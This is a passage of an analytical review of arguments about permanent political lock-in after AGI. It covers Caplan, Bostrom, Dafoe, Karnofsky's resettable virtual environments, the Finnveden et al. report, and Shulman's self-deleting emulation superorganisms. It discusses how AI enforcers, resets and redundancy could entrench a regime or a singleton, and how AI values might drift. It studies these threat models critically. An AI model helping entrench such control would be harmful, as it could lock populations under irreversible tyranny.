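These figures are hard to reconcile with Caplan's remark, in the same chapter, that a world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If a single world state would carry a 25% risk and the total risk is 5%, the probability of a single world state is at most 20% (5% divided by 25%), which few people would call likely. Either his total should be higher, or he had in mind a loose world government whose members would still count as independent countries.

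A later overview, *Stable totalitarianism*, gives a lower estimate of under 1%, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Neither figure is much evidence about lock-in over millions of years. Caplan's estimate requires a regime to last only a thousand years, which is very far from permanent. He also suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, but he gave no probability for it.

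### Whether a singleton would be tyrannical

Bostrom thought that a single world power, or singleton, need not oppress anyone. He wrote that it could contain an enormous variety of independent people and groups with different goals, as a liberal democracy does, and that its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what it did. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton that people hardly noticed in daily life, if it only guaranteed their security or carried out a few other basic tasks. Bostrom warned against assuming that every singleton would be rigid, unimaginative and eager to expand its powers, as large human bureaucracies often are.

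But Bostrom also thought a bad singleton would be harder to correct than a bad state. If one state among many ruins its economy, others may overtake it or invade it, some of its people may leave, and foreign technology may gradually reach those who stay. More successful countries can also inspire a reform or a revolution. None of this would help the victims of a bad singleton. He suggested that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within it to reduce the danger.

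Bostrom's answer shows that a singleton could be good, but not that it would stay good, because the variety of societies would last only as long as the singleton chose to protect it. He and Caplan disagreed on this point in correspondence, which Caplan reports in a footnote. Bostrom had suggested that a democratic world government might protect the world from totalitarianism better than the current system of separate states. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, but that there was at least a modest probability it would later become totalitarian. If it did, there would be no free countries left to provide a safety valve.

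Caplan's reply assumes that a democratic world government would be less stable than a totalitarian one. That may be true, since democracies regularly replace their leaders and let people argue for a different system, while a totalitarian state tries to prevent both. Even a small risk of collapse each century would become large over enough centuries, and a democracy that collapsed into lasting totalitarianism could not recover. But a democratic world government could use new technology to defend itself. If screening can keep sceptics out of a totalitarian party, it might also keep aspiring dictators out of a parliament. Neither author compared the two cases in any detail.

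They also disagreed about AI. Bostrom had argued that a country or bloc could use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate the rest of the world, without any democratic stage. Caplan thought this highly implausible, because modern communications would prevent the first country from keeping its monopoly for long enough. A short monopoly would be enough for Bostrom's argument, however, if a superintelligence could secure its position within months. So they mainly disagree about how much the leader could achieve before others caught up. Caplan makes his objection in one sentence of a footnote and doesn't discuss how fast AI might improve.

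### Robust totalitarianism and unrecoverable dystopia

A decade later, AI had a much larger role in this debate. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from the University of Oxford, listed "robust totalitarianism" first among four possible sources of catastrophe from advanced AI. The others were war between great powers, AI systems that were not fully aligned with human values, and competition that gradually erodes what people value. The agenda covers extreme risks in general, and Dafoe cautioned that covering them did not necessarily mean they were very probable.

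He expected advanced lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors to shift power from the public to elites, and especially to leaders. This could make democracies vulnerable as well as strengthen existing dictatorships. Search queries, emails, face recognition and location tracking might reveal a person's intentions and social network, which would help a state find and disrupt opposition groups.

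Besides surveillance, he discusses autonomous weapons, which might let a dictator repress the population without the consent of officers and soldiers. Dictators have needed such people to carry out their orders, and some have refused. Caplan had worried that technology would help rulers choose loyal subordinates, but with autonomous weapons, rulers would no longer need some of those subordinates.

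The rulers Dafoe fears are still human, since he treats misaligned AI as a separate risk. He also lists ways AI might help citizens. Personal AI advisers could help people take part in politics, although he thinks they might require AI close to AGI and so arrive fairly late. Other systems could help people form new political coalitions, and cryptography might let the police search for evidence of crime without seeing everyone's private data. He does not estimate whether AI would help citizens more than rulers. Nor does he argue that a totalitarian regime would be permanent. The word "robust" suggests that it would be hard to remove, but he does not say how long it would last or how it would deal with succession.

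In *The Precipice*, Ord used "unrecoverable dystopia" to mean a surviving civilisation locked into a terrible form, which made permanence part of the definition. According to the EA Forum's wiki entry *Dystopia*, he distinguished three types by how many of their inhabitants want them: undesired dystopias, which nobody wants; enforced ones, which only some people want; and desired ones, which most people want. The entry gives Orwell's *1984* as the best-known fictional example of an enforced dystopia and North Korea as an arguable real one.

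These types depend on what people want, so they don't specify whether the ruler is a human or an AI, or whether there is one at all. Bostrom's evolutionary whimper could be an undesired dystopia, since competition might produce a world nobody had chosen. The regimes Caplan and Dafoe feared would be enforced dystopias, at least at first. But Caplan also described how rulers might use drugs or genetic engineering to create a population that wanted to do whatever the government asked. Such a regime could be less violent than its predecessors, and in Ord's terms it would have changed from an enforced dystopia into a desired one, because hardly anyone would still want to end it.

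## Why past regimes ended and what AGI would change

No ruler has ever made a political order permanent, which is the most obvious evidence against lock-in. Karnofsky and Finnveden et al. both respond that earlier orders ended for particular reasons, and that advanced technology could remove most of them. Karnofsky considers why societies change in general, while Finnveden et al. consider why the governments of sovereign states have fallen or changed course.

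### Karnofsky's five factors

In his follow-up on lock-in, Karnofsky names five sources of change that technology could weaken, and describes what digital people would change in each.

Aging and death eventually force every powerful person to give up power. Rulers can try to pass it to children or allies, but a lot changes with each handover, and there are many over a very long period. Digital people need not age or die, so a group of them that controlled part of the galaxy might never have to hand over power.

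The rest of the population changes too, as each generation replaces the one before, and this shifts both values and the balance of power. Karnofsky thinks this turnover has been quite a big cause of change so far. He expects digital people would be productive enough to quickly fill any area to its capacity. With no deaths and no room for newcomers, the population might stay the same or change only in small, controlled ways. This assumes that someone controls copying. Otherwise, a digital population could change much faster than a biological one, since an operator could make a thousand copies of some people and stop running others.

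Karnofsky uses "chaos" to mean that governments have only a limited ability to monitor and intervene in their societies. Technology has already extended this ability. Whoever controlled the server running a community of digital people could observe and control everything about them, and powerful figures could make many copies of themselves to do the monitoring and enforcement.

Natural events, such as a change in climate or a shortage of resources, have also disrupted societies. Digital people would need few resources and might not run short for billions of years.

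The last factor is the search for improvement. Most governments today don't want to keep everything as it is, because elected politicians answer to millions of voters and try to make their lives better. Karnofsky argues that this motive could fade. Technology would give people far more control over the world, and the rate of improvement would eventually have to slow, so some government might decide to keep what it had. This argument is less convincing than his others, because a society could run out of useful inventions and still disagree about justice or religion, and such disagreements have caused much of the political change in history.

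Karnofsky treats military competition between societies separately, because he sees no particular reason to expect technology to end it.

### A virtual environment that resets

Karnofsky's essay on digital people describes how a ruler might remove several of these factors at once. The process has four steps:

1. A community of digital people forms its own government, either with the consent of its original government or by overpowering it.
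2. The new government turns authoritarian and repeals basic rights.
3. Its leader gets access to the source code of the virtual environment that everyone lives in, or uses robots to alter the server physically.
4. The leader programs the environment so that certain things can never change, such as who is in power. If one of them is about to change, the software blocks the action or returns the environment to an earlier state.

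A reset could include the people as well as their surroundings. Suppose one of the leader's guards starts to plot against him. In an ordinary dictatorship, someone would have to discover the plot, and someone loyal would have to stop it. In the virtual environment, the software only has to detect that the leader is about to lose power. It can then restore a saved state from when the guard was still loyal, and the guard will not remember plotting. But the same person in the same circumstances might well plot again, so the community could repeat the same few years indefinitely unless the software also changed something.

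Some properties would be easier to protect than others. Software could easily check who holds an office, but checking whether a religion was still dominant would be harder, since people might keep its name and rituals while changing their beliefs. To protect something this complex, a ruler would need a way to store and apply detailed judgments about it.

None of this protects the server against attack from outside. Karnofsky also thinks any technology would have similar consequences if it allowed both extreme control over people's experiences and the copying of human minds. His argument therefore depends less on brain emulation, but it still doesn't cover biological humans, because nobody could reset them. The 2022 report covers this case, since it only requires the AI systems that run and defend an institution to be stable.

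### Four causes in the 2022 report

Finnveden and colleagues discuss four causes of instability: foreign intervention, aging and death, new technologies that favour new values, and internal rebellion. They say the causes overlap and the list isn't exhaustive.

Foreign intervention can end a regime through invasion, as it did the "Thousand-Year Reich" and the Aztec empire, which was about a century old when Spanish conquistadors and their native allies attacked it. Outsiders can also change a state without conquering it. While Japan was fairly isolated under the Tokugawa shoguns, it suppressed the use of guns almost completely, and this policy was stable as long as no outsiders threatened the country. When an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government returned to firearms, presumably because it feared a conflict with well-equipped foreigners.

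A world government would face no threat of foreign intervention. Finnveden and colleagues point out that such a government has been technologically feasible only for a short time, so its absence to date is little evidence about the future. Their argument requires only that one would be feasible if a large enough part of the world wanted it. AGI would therefore remove the threat of foreign intervention only if the world also unified politically.

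Their discussion of aging and death largely matches Karnofsky's, but they add that AGI systems could hold power themselves. These systems wouldn't age, and if an institution stored copies of them in many places, no accident or assassination could destroy them all.

New technologies can change values in two ways. They can give an advantage to people who already hold certain values, which brings those people influence and imitators. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that agriculture did this by leading larger groups to live close together, which favoured hierarchy over equality. New technologies can also change how ideas spread, as the printing press did when it helped Protestantism grow.

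This cause would disappear at technological maturity, when people have invented all major technologies. Finnveden and colleagues argue that it might stop mattering earlier. An advantage from new technology can decide who wins only if the competing groups are fairly evenly matched, and it would hardly help a powerless faction against a coalition with an unlimited supply of loyal AI systems. They also expect values to constrain AI systems less than they constrain people. A monarchy may need its subjects to hold religious beliefs that justify the monarch's rule, since their egalitarian instincts might otherwise lead them to object, but AI systems could share the monarch's goal without needing such beliefs.

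A new technology like the printing press might still spread new values to the whole population under such a regime. This would be compatible with global value lock-in, which concerns only the values of powerful actors.

Finnveden and colleagues divide internal rebellions into two types. In some, essential supporters of the state, such as the army, carry out the coup or let it happen. In others, the rebels win even though the state's supporters consistently oppose them. Aligned AGI would prevent the first type if it replaced the human supporters, and a large enough difference in power between the regime and its population would prevent the second. They also note that coups sometimes increase stability by stopping leaders from making changes. The Soviet hardliners who tried and failed to remove Gorbachev in 1991 had this aim.

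### How much succession matters

The evidence on the effect of aging and death is conflicting. Caplan argued that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Finnveden and colleagues contrasted this with an analysis by Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, and concluded that the size of the effect is unclear.

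Sandberg described his analysis in a podcast episode by Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*. He fitted a Cox proportional hazards model to databases of political leaders, which include measures of how authoritarian each leader was. This model estimates a leader's risk of losing power at each point in his rule and how much a factor such as age multiplies that risk. Sandberg then used it to model a world in which authoritarian leaders didn't age. Their average time in power, normally about 12 years or more, increased by four years.

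Sandberg attributed the small effect to how dictators usually lose power. A new dictator has many enemies and a high risk of being overthrown. The risk declines as he gets rid of his competitors, stays fairly low, and then slowly rises, partly because of aging. Relatively few dictators die at home in bed, and most fall to the dangerous people around them. He was more worried about universities, where a professor who never aged could become ever more skilled at academic intrigue, and he proposed term limits as a remedy.

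In 2022, Finnveden and colleagues described Sandberg's results as forthcoming, but no published version seems to have appeared since. A commenter on *Forever Leaders* (Howard, 2024), a short post on the forum LessWrong, mentioned the four-year figure and linked to another forum comment. Without a paper, nobody else can check which leaders Sandberg included, how he modelled age or how uncertain his estimate was.

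Even if the figure is right, one ruler with an exceptionally long reign could be enough for lock-in, and an average doesn't show how long the longest reigns would be. The average would also rise by four years if an end to aging made no difference to 99 dictators out of 100 and gave the last one another 400 years. Another commenter on Howard's post made the related point that dictatorships differ from democracies more in how much the length of leaders' rule varies than in its average.

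According to Wiblin and Harris, Caplan gave an ageless Stalin an 80% chance of still ruling Russia in 2018, and Sandberg disagreed. If the risk were the same every year, Caplan's figure would give Stalin about a one in 300 chance of losing power each year after 1953. On the same assumption, a dictator who could expect to rule for 16 years (Sandberg's average plus the extra four) would have only about a 2% chance of lasting the 65 years from 1953 to 2018. Some of this gap may arise because the average includes rulers who fell almost at once, whereas Stalin had already eliminated his rivals. But even at Caplan's rate, Stalin would have only about a 3% chance of ruling for a thousand years and practically none of ruling for a million. Ending aging would therefore not produce lock-in on either man's figures.

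Political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied what happened to the regimes of all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns* reports that the regime remained intact through the following year in 87% of these cases, compared with 43% when a leader left in any other way, such as through a coup or civil war. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor conclude in *When Dictators Die* (2016) that the deaths of today's aging autocrats will probably leave their systems in place.

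This finding and Caplan's account don't necessarily conflict, because the finding is about whether regimes survived a leader's death and Caplan's account is about whether their policies did. Stalin and Mao both died in office during the period, and both of their regimes were intact a year later. In Caplan's account, their deaths still led to the end of totalitarian rule, because the successors kept the institutions and changed the policies. A dictator's death may therefore pose little threat to institutional lock-in but a much greater one to value lock-in. A study that followed policies for decades after each of the 79 deaths would test this better than Caplan's few cases can.

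An end to aging could also make rebellion more likely. *Alternation through Death* (2018) uses data from 160 countries between 1960 and 2008 and finds that violent rebellion becomes less likely as a dictator gets older. The proposed explanation is that rivals would rather wait for an old dictator to die than risk a revolt. The paper finds no such effect in democracies, where the opposition can wait for the next election. Rivals of an ageless dictator would lose this reason to wait. If Sandberg's model removed the effect of aging but left the behaviour of rivals unchanged, even four extra years might be an overestimate.

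Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. He attributes the democratic figure to regular turnover, which supports Sandberg's view that rules can get leaders replaced before they die. The higher age of dictators doesn't show that they rule for longer, though, since some may have taken power later in life.

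The four-year figure weakens the 2022 report's argument only slightly, because AGI would do more than end aging. If most dictators lose power to the people around them, the more important change would be that a ruler no longer needed those people. The argument would then depend mostly on whether the AI systems that replaced them stayed loyal.

### Whether removing these causes would be enough

Removing the known causes of collapse doesn't guarantee stability. An average rule of 16 years implies a risk of about 6% a year. If AGI removed 99% of that risk, the remaining 0.06% a year would still end the regime after about 1,700 years on average. A million-year regime would need an annual risk of one in ten million, which is about 6,000 times lower. Historical evidence can't rule out other causes this rare, because a cause that arises once in ten million years of rule would almost certainly have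 left no example.

Finnveden and colleagues conclude only from their list that past instability isn't strong evidence that stability will be impossible. This follows if the causes they describe account for most past collapses. Their case that stability is possible rests on separate arguments about preserving values and defending an institution, and they admit that they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift in AI systems' values. Karnofsky is more tentative, calling his discussion of lock-in "relatively thin" and one of the more under-developed parts of his series, and saying he is far from confident in his thinking about it.

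AGI could also create new causes of instability. Finnveden and colleagues expect it to speed up social processes and technological progress, which cause most wars and shifts of power, so biological humans might see a lot of turmoil in a single year. The period just after AGI arrives could therefore be less stable than any earlier one. They also suggest that some cyberattacks might cause worldwide problems in a highly centralised world but not in a decentralised one. Karnofsky's virtual environment would have a similar weakness, because anyone who gained control of the reset software would control the whole society.

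Finnveden and colleagues imagine a well-meaning institution that wants to keep power, do what its population wants, and avoid interfering too much with people's beliefs or the technologies that influence them. If a new technology led the population to want a different institution, the existing one would have to give up one of these aims. A tyrant who cared only about power would not face this choice, and so could survive a technology that brought down the well-meaning institution.

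But stability might require much less effort than these difficulties suggest. Finnveden and colleagues think the world's values might stabilise by default if four conditions held at once: technological maturity, human immortality, a cheap and reliable way to align AI with any goal, and AI systems that were equally capable whatever their final goals. The last condition would largely stop some values from outcompeting others. They call this combination "not very unlikely" but don't estimate its probability. Even then, immortal people could change their minds.

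## Whether values could be preserved without drift

People who never died could still change their minds, so Finnveden and colleagues base their case for stability on machines. They call their argument for lossless storage of values solid, but they are less sure that AI systems would keep acting faithfully on those values. Most of the objections on the Effective Altruism Forum were to the second claim.

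### Stored minds and written texts

Writing already lets people influence the world after they die. Finnveden and colleagues observe that the people who wrote the Bible have more influence on today's world than people who lived before writing. But a text holds fairly little information, and the Bible's writers didn't write down enough of their views for anyone to work out what they would have thought about a moral problem raised by a new technology.

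A stored mind would hold much more than a written document. If whole brain emulation became possible, an institution could preserve its founders' minds and ask them about any new case. Without emulation, it could use an AGI system that had discussed the founders' ideas with them at length, including many borderline cases, and that kept a large archive from which to predict their opinions. Suppose the founders want a permanent ban on weapons of mass destruction. A treaty might list the weapons that existed when they signed it, but a stored mind that understood the ban's purpose could judge whether the ban covered a device invented 10,000 years later.

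This is why Finnveden and colleagues think that an institution could lock in complicated values as well as simple ones. A stored mind could judge whether a religion was still dominant, which would be hard for the software in Karnofsky's virtual environment.

### How error correction works

A record that lasts for millions of years has to survive hardware faults. The simplest protection is to store several copies of the data and go by the majority. If the faults are independent, the chance that they corrupt a majority falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. Better error-correcting codes need less space. The noisy-channel theorem from information theory shows that lengthening a sufficiently long message by a small constant factor can make the chance of error as small as desired.

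A stored mind also has to think, and errors could build up over a long computation. To prevent this, a computer can split the work into parts, run each part on several pieces of hardware and pass on the most common result. Running a computation of w operations this way takes a number of operations proportional to w log(w). A trillion-operation computation therefore needs only twice as much redundancy per operation as a million-operation one.

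These methods require discrete data, such as ones and zeros. Almost all AI systems already use discrete numbers, and a digital computer can simulate an analogue one to any precision. Error correction for quantum computers is less advanced, but Finnveden and colleagues know of no credible reason why AGI would need to run on one.

### One petabyte for a billion years

A commenter posting as Trammell was not convinced that the report had shown this. However much redundancy a record has, an error becomes likely over a long enough period. Trammell asked how much redundant data would have to be added to a petabyte (a million gigabytes) for the chance of any error in a billion years to fall below 1%.

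Finnveden answered with a rough calculation that started from a published failure rate for ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ errors per bit per day. Nobody designs this type of memory for long-term stability, so he thought engineers could probably lower the rate a lot. In his scheme, the computer keeps several copies of each bit and resets them all to the majority value once a day. An error becomes permanent only if most of the copies flip on the same day.

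A billion years is about 3.65 × 10¹¹ days. A single copy would therefore have about 5.5 errors on average, and its chance of having none is e^(−5.5), or about 0.4%.

With three copies, two have to flip on the same day for a bit to end up wrong. There are three possible pairs, so the daily chance is 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)², which adds up to about 2.5 in ten billion per bit over a billion years. A petabyte has 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, so about two million would still end up wrong. With five copies, three have to flip on the same day, which can happen in ten ways, so the daily chance is 10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³. That is small enough to protect the whole petabyte.

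| Copies of each bit | Chance of an error in a given bit over a billion years | Result for the petabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | Almost every bit suffers an error |
| 3 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | About two million wrong bits |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 99.99% chance of no errors at all |

Daily voting doesn't help if an earthquake destroys the computer or someone deletes a file by accident. Finnveden therefore added backups at different places on Earth. He assumed that each site had a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any given day, or roughly one loss every three years, and that someone would replace the lost data within a day. With five sites, the chance that all of them fail on the same day at least once in a billion years is about 0.04%. Storing five copies of each bit at each of the five sites makes the record 25 times as large as the original, and the total risk is well below Trammell's 1%.

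Protecting the data for longer would take surprisingly little extra storage. On the same assumptions, five copies of each bit would have only about a 90% chance of preserving the petabyte for a trillion years, but seven copies would reduce the risk of failure to about five in a trillion. A sixth site would protect against local accidents. With seven copies at each site, the full record would be 42 times as large as the original.

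The calculation is convincing for independent faults, but a mistake in the vote-counting software could corrupt every copy, as could an intruder with access to every site. If such an event had a one in a billion chance of happening each year, the chance of it happening within a billion years would be 63%, and extra copies would not reduce that chance. Finnveden and colleagues accept that they can't assume independence for large-scale interference. They conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy the record, so the storage argument depends on their separate argument that an institution could prevent both.

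The scheme also needs people or machines to supply electricity and replace old hardware. Finnveden was unsure how hard it would be to build a drive that could sit untouched for a billion years, since a magnetic disk could lose its magnetism. So the scheme could preserve values within a functioning civilisation, but perhaps not through a long collapse.

Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, later endorsed the storage argument and wrote that nobody had worked on it explicitly since 2022. It proposed several ways to use the argument against a bad regime. One is to add random noise to the numerical weights of an AI system that is enforcing a lock-in, so that its behaviour changes. The noise would probably make the system worse at everything else too, and it would have to get past the regime's error correction, which exists to repair such damage.

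### Whether redundancy would be a handicap

If a record takes up 25 times its original size, 96% of the storage is used for redundancy. Trammell asked whether a civilisation that accepted this overhead would lose out to rivals that didn't.

Finnveden agreed that the extra storage would be a serious handicap if a civilisation protected every bit it ever used. But it might only need to protect a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers. If protected data took 25 times the storage, protecting 1% of the civilisation's data would increase its total storage by 24%, and protecting 0.01% would increase it by about 0.24%.

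He also suggested that stability could be a competitive advantage. Cancer doesn't usually make a person fitter, and random errors might similarly weaken a future civilisation rather than just slowly change its values. They might split it into quarrelling factions that a united enemy could easily conquer. A civilisation that didn't care about preserving its values would then have about as much reason to prevent errors as one that did.

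Trammell added that even a singleton with no rivals might accept some risk of drift in exchange for ten times as much usable storage. Finnveden replied that a singleton would be extremely rich anyway. If limited wealth could satisfy its values, it could easily protect against drift. If it always wanted more, it would notice that most resources are in space, and it would be just as anxious to keep anyone with different values from using them. He granted that a singleton might not bother to prevent drift if it cared less about the distant future, or if it didn't much mind the most likely kinds of drift.

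His reply deals well with the cost of storage, but a civilisation that kept its values stable by restricting what its AI systems could learn might still fall behind one that let its systems learn freely. Protecting a few files would not prevent this.

### An easier alignment problem

Perfectly storing an institution's values would not help if the AI systems acting on the record had other aims. Finnveden and colleagues count a system as aligned with an institution's goal if it pursues the goal competently and fails only by accident, never by trying to undermine the institution. They argue that aligned systems would hardly ever bring down an institution with backups everywhere, because it could survive ordinary mistakes.

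They accept that alignment might be very difficult, but argue that lock-in requires only a relatively simple version of it. The AI systems would not need to be much more capable than people, because human-level systems seem sufficient. They also would not need to compete with unaligned systems, since an institution in control of the world could ban those. The institution could therefore use very slow and expensive alignment methods, such as studying a system's internal workings in great detail.

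The systems' values would also not have to match the founders' values exactly. Suppose each human generation kept 99% of the values it inherited. Half of the founders' values would be gone after about 70 generations, or less than 2,000 years. A single handover to AI that lost 10% of the values would preserve less at first, but more from the eleventh generation onwards, provided the AI never changed afterwards. An AI enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction could judge some borderline cases differently from its creators and still stop every serious violation.

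Each of these concessions has a drawback. An institution can forbid rival systems only once it controls the world, and it may need AI to gain that control. If so, its first systems would have to be both aligned and competitive, which is the harder problem. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty, that there may be no time to solve alignment after AGI is in wide use. Approximate alignment preserves mistakes along with the values. A small error might not matter for a weapons ban, but if the goal were to fill the galaxy with happy people, a slightly wrong idea of happiness could waste most of the galaxy, and that outcome would be just as stable as the intended one.

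An emulation would already have human goals, because it copies a human brain. But people partly want things for themselves, so two copies of the same person might each pursue their own happiness and come into conflict. Human values also drift for reasons that would be of no use to an institution. Finnveden and colleagues therefore expect newly designed AI to give an institution more control than emulations would. They also expect it to arrive first.

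### Why accurate storage does not stop drift

Error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but a correctly running program can still reach new conclusions. An AI system that acts in the world has to learn facts and adjust its rules of thumb, and this learning could change its values even if the hardware makes no errors.

The risk of drift from learning depends on how the system represents its goals. If the goals were in a separate file that learning never altered, an institution could protect the file. When another commenter, Jim Buhler, raised this possibility, Finnveden agreed that it would make most of the report's discussion of drift unnecessary. But human values seem to be a mixture of many intuitions, habits and patterns of thought, and if AGI's values are similar, new experiences might occasionally shift them.

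Most goals also depend on other concepts, whose meaning can change. Suppose an AI system enforces a rule that every person has one vote, and people then learn to copy themselves. Even with a perfect record of the rule, the system would have to decide whether a thousand copies of one voter get a thousand votes. Either answer could be a faithful interpretation of the rule or a change to it.

Finnveden and colleagues list four reasons why people's values change: hunger and other biological conditions, aging, social pressure, and new information or arguments. They suspect that the tendency to change in these ways was useful to our ancestors, and think that developers who understood how training forms goals could reduce or remove it in AI systems. An AI system need not become more conservative with age or adopt its neighbours' opinions. The influence of new information is harder to remove, because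 a system that ignored new information could not do its job.

### Shulman's superorganisms

The idea of controlling drift by replacing minds before they can change is older than the 2022 report. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

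His argument begins with productivity. An operator could save an emulation when it was rested and at its best, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. The operator could also try different kinds of training on thousands of copies, keep the best and delete the others. Emulations that cared mainly about their own survival would resist these practices, whereas members of a superorganism would agree to them.

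Shulman thought some people would already be willing to live on these terms. He cited a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone with this view might regard being deleted and replaced with last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts the risk of death for her country. In a competitive market, wages would fall until they barely covered the cost of running an emulation, so even a modest productivity advantage would let superorganisms price everyone else out.

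The same method would stabilise values. Copies of one saved emulation start with the same loyalties, and the operator can examine them thoroughly before making more copies. Experience might change a copy, so each would agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by a fresh copy of the original. Shulman wrote that a government could staff its army, bureaucracy and police with billions of these copies, which could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

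He also thought two governments that distrusted each other could use them to check each other's compliance with a treaty. The governments could send joint teams of inspectors made up of copies loyal to each side. If the inspectors regularly returned to a saved state, neither side would have to fear that they would remember its secrets. Enough of these agreements could combine many superorganisms into a global singleton. In *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), Hanson read the paper as another argument that a single powerful mind would soon rule the world.

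Shulman also recognized that competition could undermine values. A superorganism might go bankrupt if it refused a software change that made emulations more productive but risked altering what they cared about. He therefore suggested carefully shaping the character of the first emulations, since a singleton might not form until after competition had changed the population. His paper supports both sides of the exchange between Trammell and Finnveden, because it implies that competition would reward groups with stable values but also pressure them to risk those values.

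The paper discusses only emulations, but Shulman's 2010 Oxford talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, applied the argument to intelligent software in general, as did the 2022 report.

### Keeping an institution faithful

Finnveden and colleagues propose that an institution could stay faithful to its values even if individual AI systems sometimes drifted. For important or unfamiliar decisions, it could restart an original mind from storage and ask it for a judgment. The restored mind would have had no chance to drift and would learn only what it needed for the case.

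An AI judge restored from a million-year-old copy would need a long education before it could rule on a dispute in a transformed society, and that education might influence its ruling. To test for this, the institution could restore several copies, present the evidence to each in a different order, and let them discuss the case. If their answers depended on the order, something irrelevant was affecting their judgment. The institution could also give an uninformed copy an accurate summary of what the informed copies had decided. If the uninformed copy was sure that the decision broke a rule it never wanted anyone to break, the informed copies had probably drifted.

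For routine work, the institution could often return its systems to an earlier state. Systems that needed long experience, such as those doing research, could work under supervisors with less exposure to whatever might change their values. The supervisors might not understand every decision, but they could stop catastrophic ones. Several systems could also do the same task and decide by majority vote.

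Voting has the same weakness here as in storage, which is that errors may be correlated. If 101 judges each had an independent 10% chance of making a mistake, a mistaken majority would be practically impossible. But copies of one mind are not independent, so an argument that misleads one of them might well mislead them all and produce a unanimous wrong verdict.

An institution that feared drift could keep its systems away from any argument that caused trouble, or even stop philosophical inquiry altogether. Finnveden and colleagues note that even an incoherent set of values might survive if nobody ever examined it. The institution could go further and halt technological and social change, so that no unfamiliar situation arose. Finnveden and colleagues hope that few institutions would choose to do this. They leave open whether institutions that allowed philosophy would all arrive at similar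 values. If so, only institutions that stopped it could preserve a wide variety of values.

Constantly resetting human minds would be a serious wrong, and AI systems might also have interests that matter morally. Finnveden and colleagues suggest it might be possible to design AI systems that resets wouldn't harm. They also point out that unscrupulous rulers could use these methods even if doing so was wrong.

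They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. Setting aside the danger of meeting aliens, they also think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments support a probability of at least 20% that this is possible.

### The hedonium case

Finnveden and colleagues wrote that they knew of no particular, credible objection to total stability. On the day they posted the report, Wei Dai offered one in the comments. He imagined a civilisation that has locked in hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should create as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible. The civilisation converts its resources into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce the most pleasure. One of its AI systems then finds an argument that a new design would produce twice as much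 pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but most of the civilisation's AI systems share a flaw in reasoning that leads them to accept it. The civilisation adopts the design and produces something other than pleasure.

No stored bit has changed in this example, and every system still aims to create pleasure. Restoring the original judges might not help, since they could have the same flaw. Wei Dai also considered a civilisation that locked in one specific design of hedonium instead of the general theory. That design might already be flawed, or a bad argument could persuade the civilisation that the best way to get more hedonium was to trade with beings elsewhere in the multiverse whom it could never contact. He doubted that anyone could build a filter that reliably blocked all such arguments, and hoped that people would come to understand correct reasoning well enough to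 design AI without these flaws.

Finnveden broadly agreed. He considered it an open question how reliably a civilisation would reason if it kept thinking about its values. It could repeat its reasoning under many different conditions and have many people and AI systems review each argument. His best guess was that a competent civilisation that aimed for the truth would probably succeed, especially if its members were open-minded and had plenty of time. As for the filter, a civilisation could be "unreasonably conservative". Most of its AI systems would do narrow jobs, a few would develop technology and none would do anything resembling philosophy, though he said this seemed like a bad idea.

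Wei Dai questioned whether a civilisation could stop doing philosophy and still develop technology, because deciding how to use a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. If he is right, the conservative option would mean almost complete stagnation.

The objection is strongest against goals that require a civilisation to search for the best possible arrangement of matter. The search would cover many strange designs, and a mistake about any of them could redirect the whole civilisation. The objection is weaker against a ban on certain weapons, because enforcing the ban doesn't require new theories. It also doesn't rule out lock-in, since a civilisation that adopted the wrong design might keep it forever, even though nobody had intended that outcome.

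### The cost of stability

Riedel reminded Wei Dai that the report was mostly about technological feasibility. Wei Dai was not sure that feasibility meant much without an estimate of what lock-in would sacrifice. If the only way to achieve it wasted 99% of the universe's potential value, that would be more important to know than that it was possible. He conceded that he might be unfair. He already thought that lock-in was clearly feasible with extreme sacrifices and wanted to know whether it was feasible with acceptable ones, but other readers might not have accepted even the first point.

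He identifies a real gap, because Finnveden and colleagues do not estimate how much development a civilisation would have to give up for a given amount of stability. Stopping all change is the remedy most certain to prevent drift, but it also sacrifices the most development. Restored judges and supervision would let a civilisation keep developing, but they are less certain to work. An institution that valued progress might find the sacrifice too great, whereas a dictator who only wanted to remain in power might not care.

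### Whether lock-in contradicts pessimism about alignment

Michael Plant saw a tension between the report and the usual warnings that people will fail to align AI and be unable to switch it off. The report warns instead that people might align AI well enough to preserve bad values forever, partly by restarting it.

Finnveden answered that the report only claimed that people could solve alignment with enough time and effort, which many pessimists accept. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists, who wrote that humanity could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if it had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. Yudkowsky fears that people will have to get it right on the first critical attempt, without the textbook. Finnveden also told another commenter that the report's methods were not meant as new suggestions for solving alignment under realistic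 time limits.

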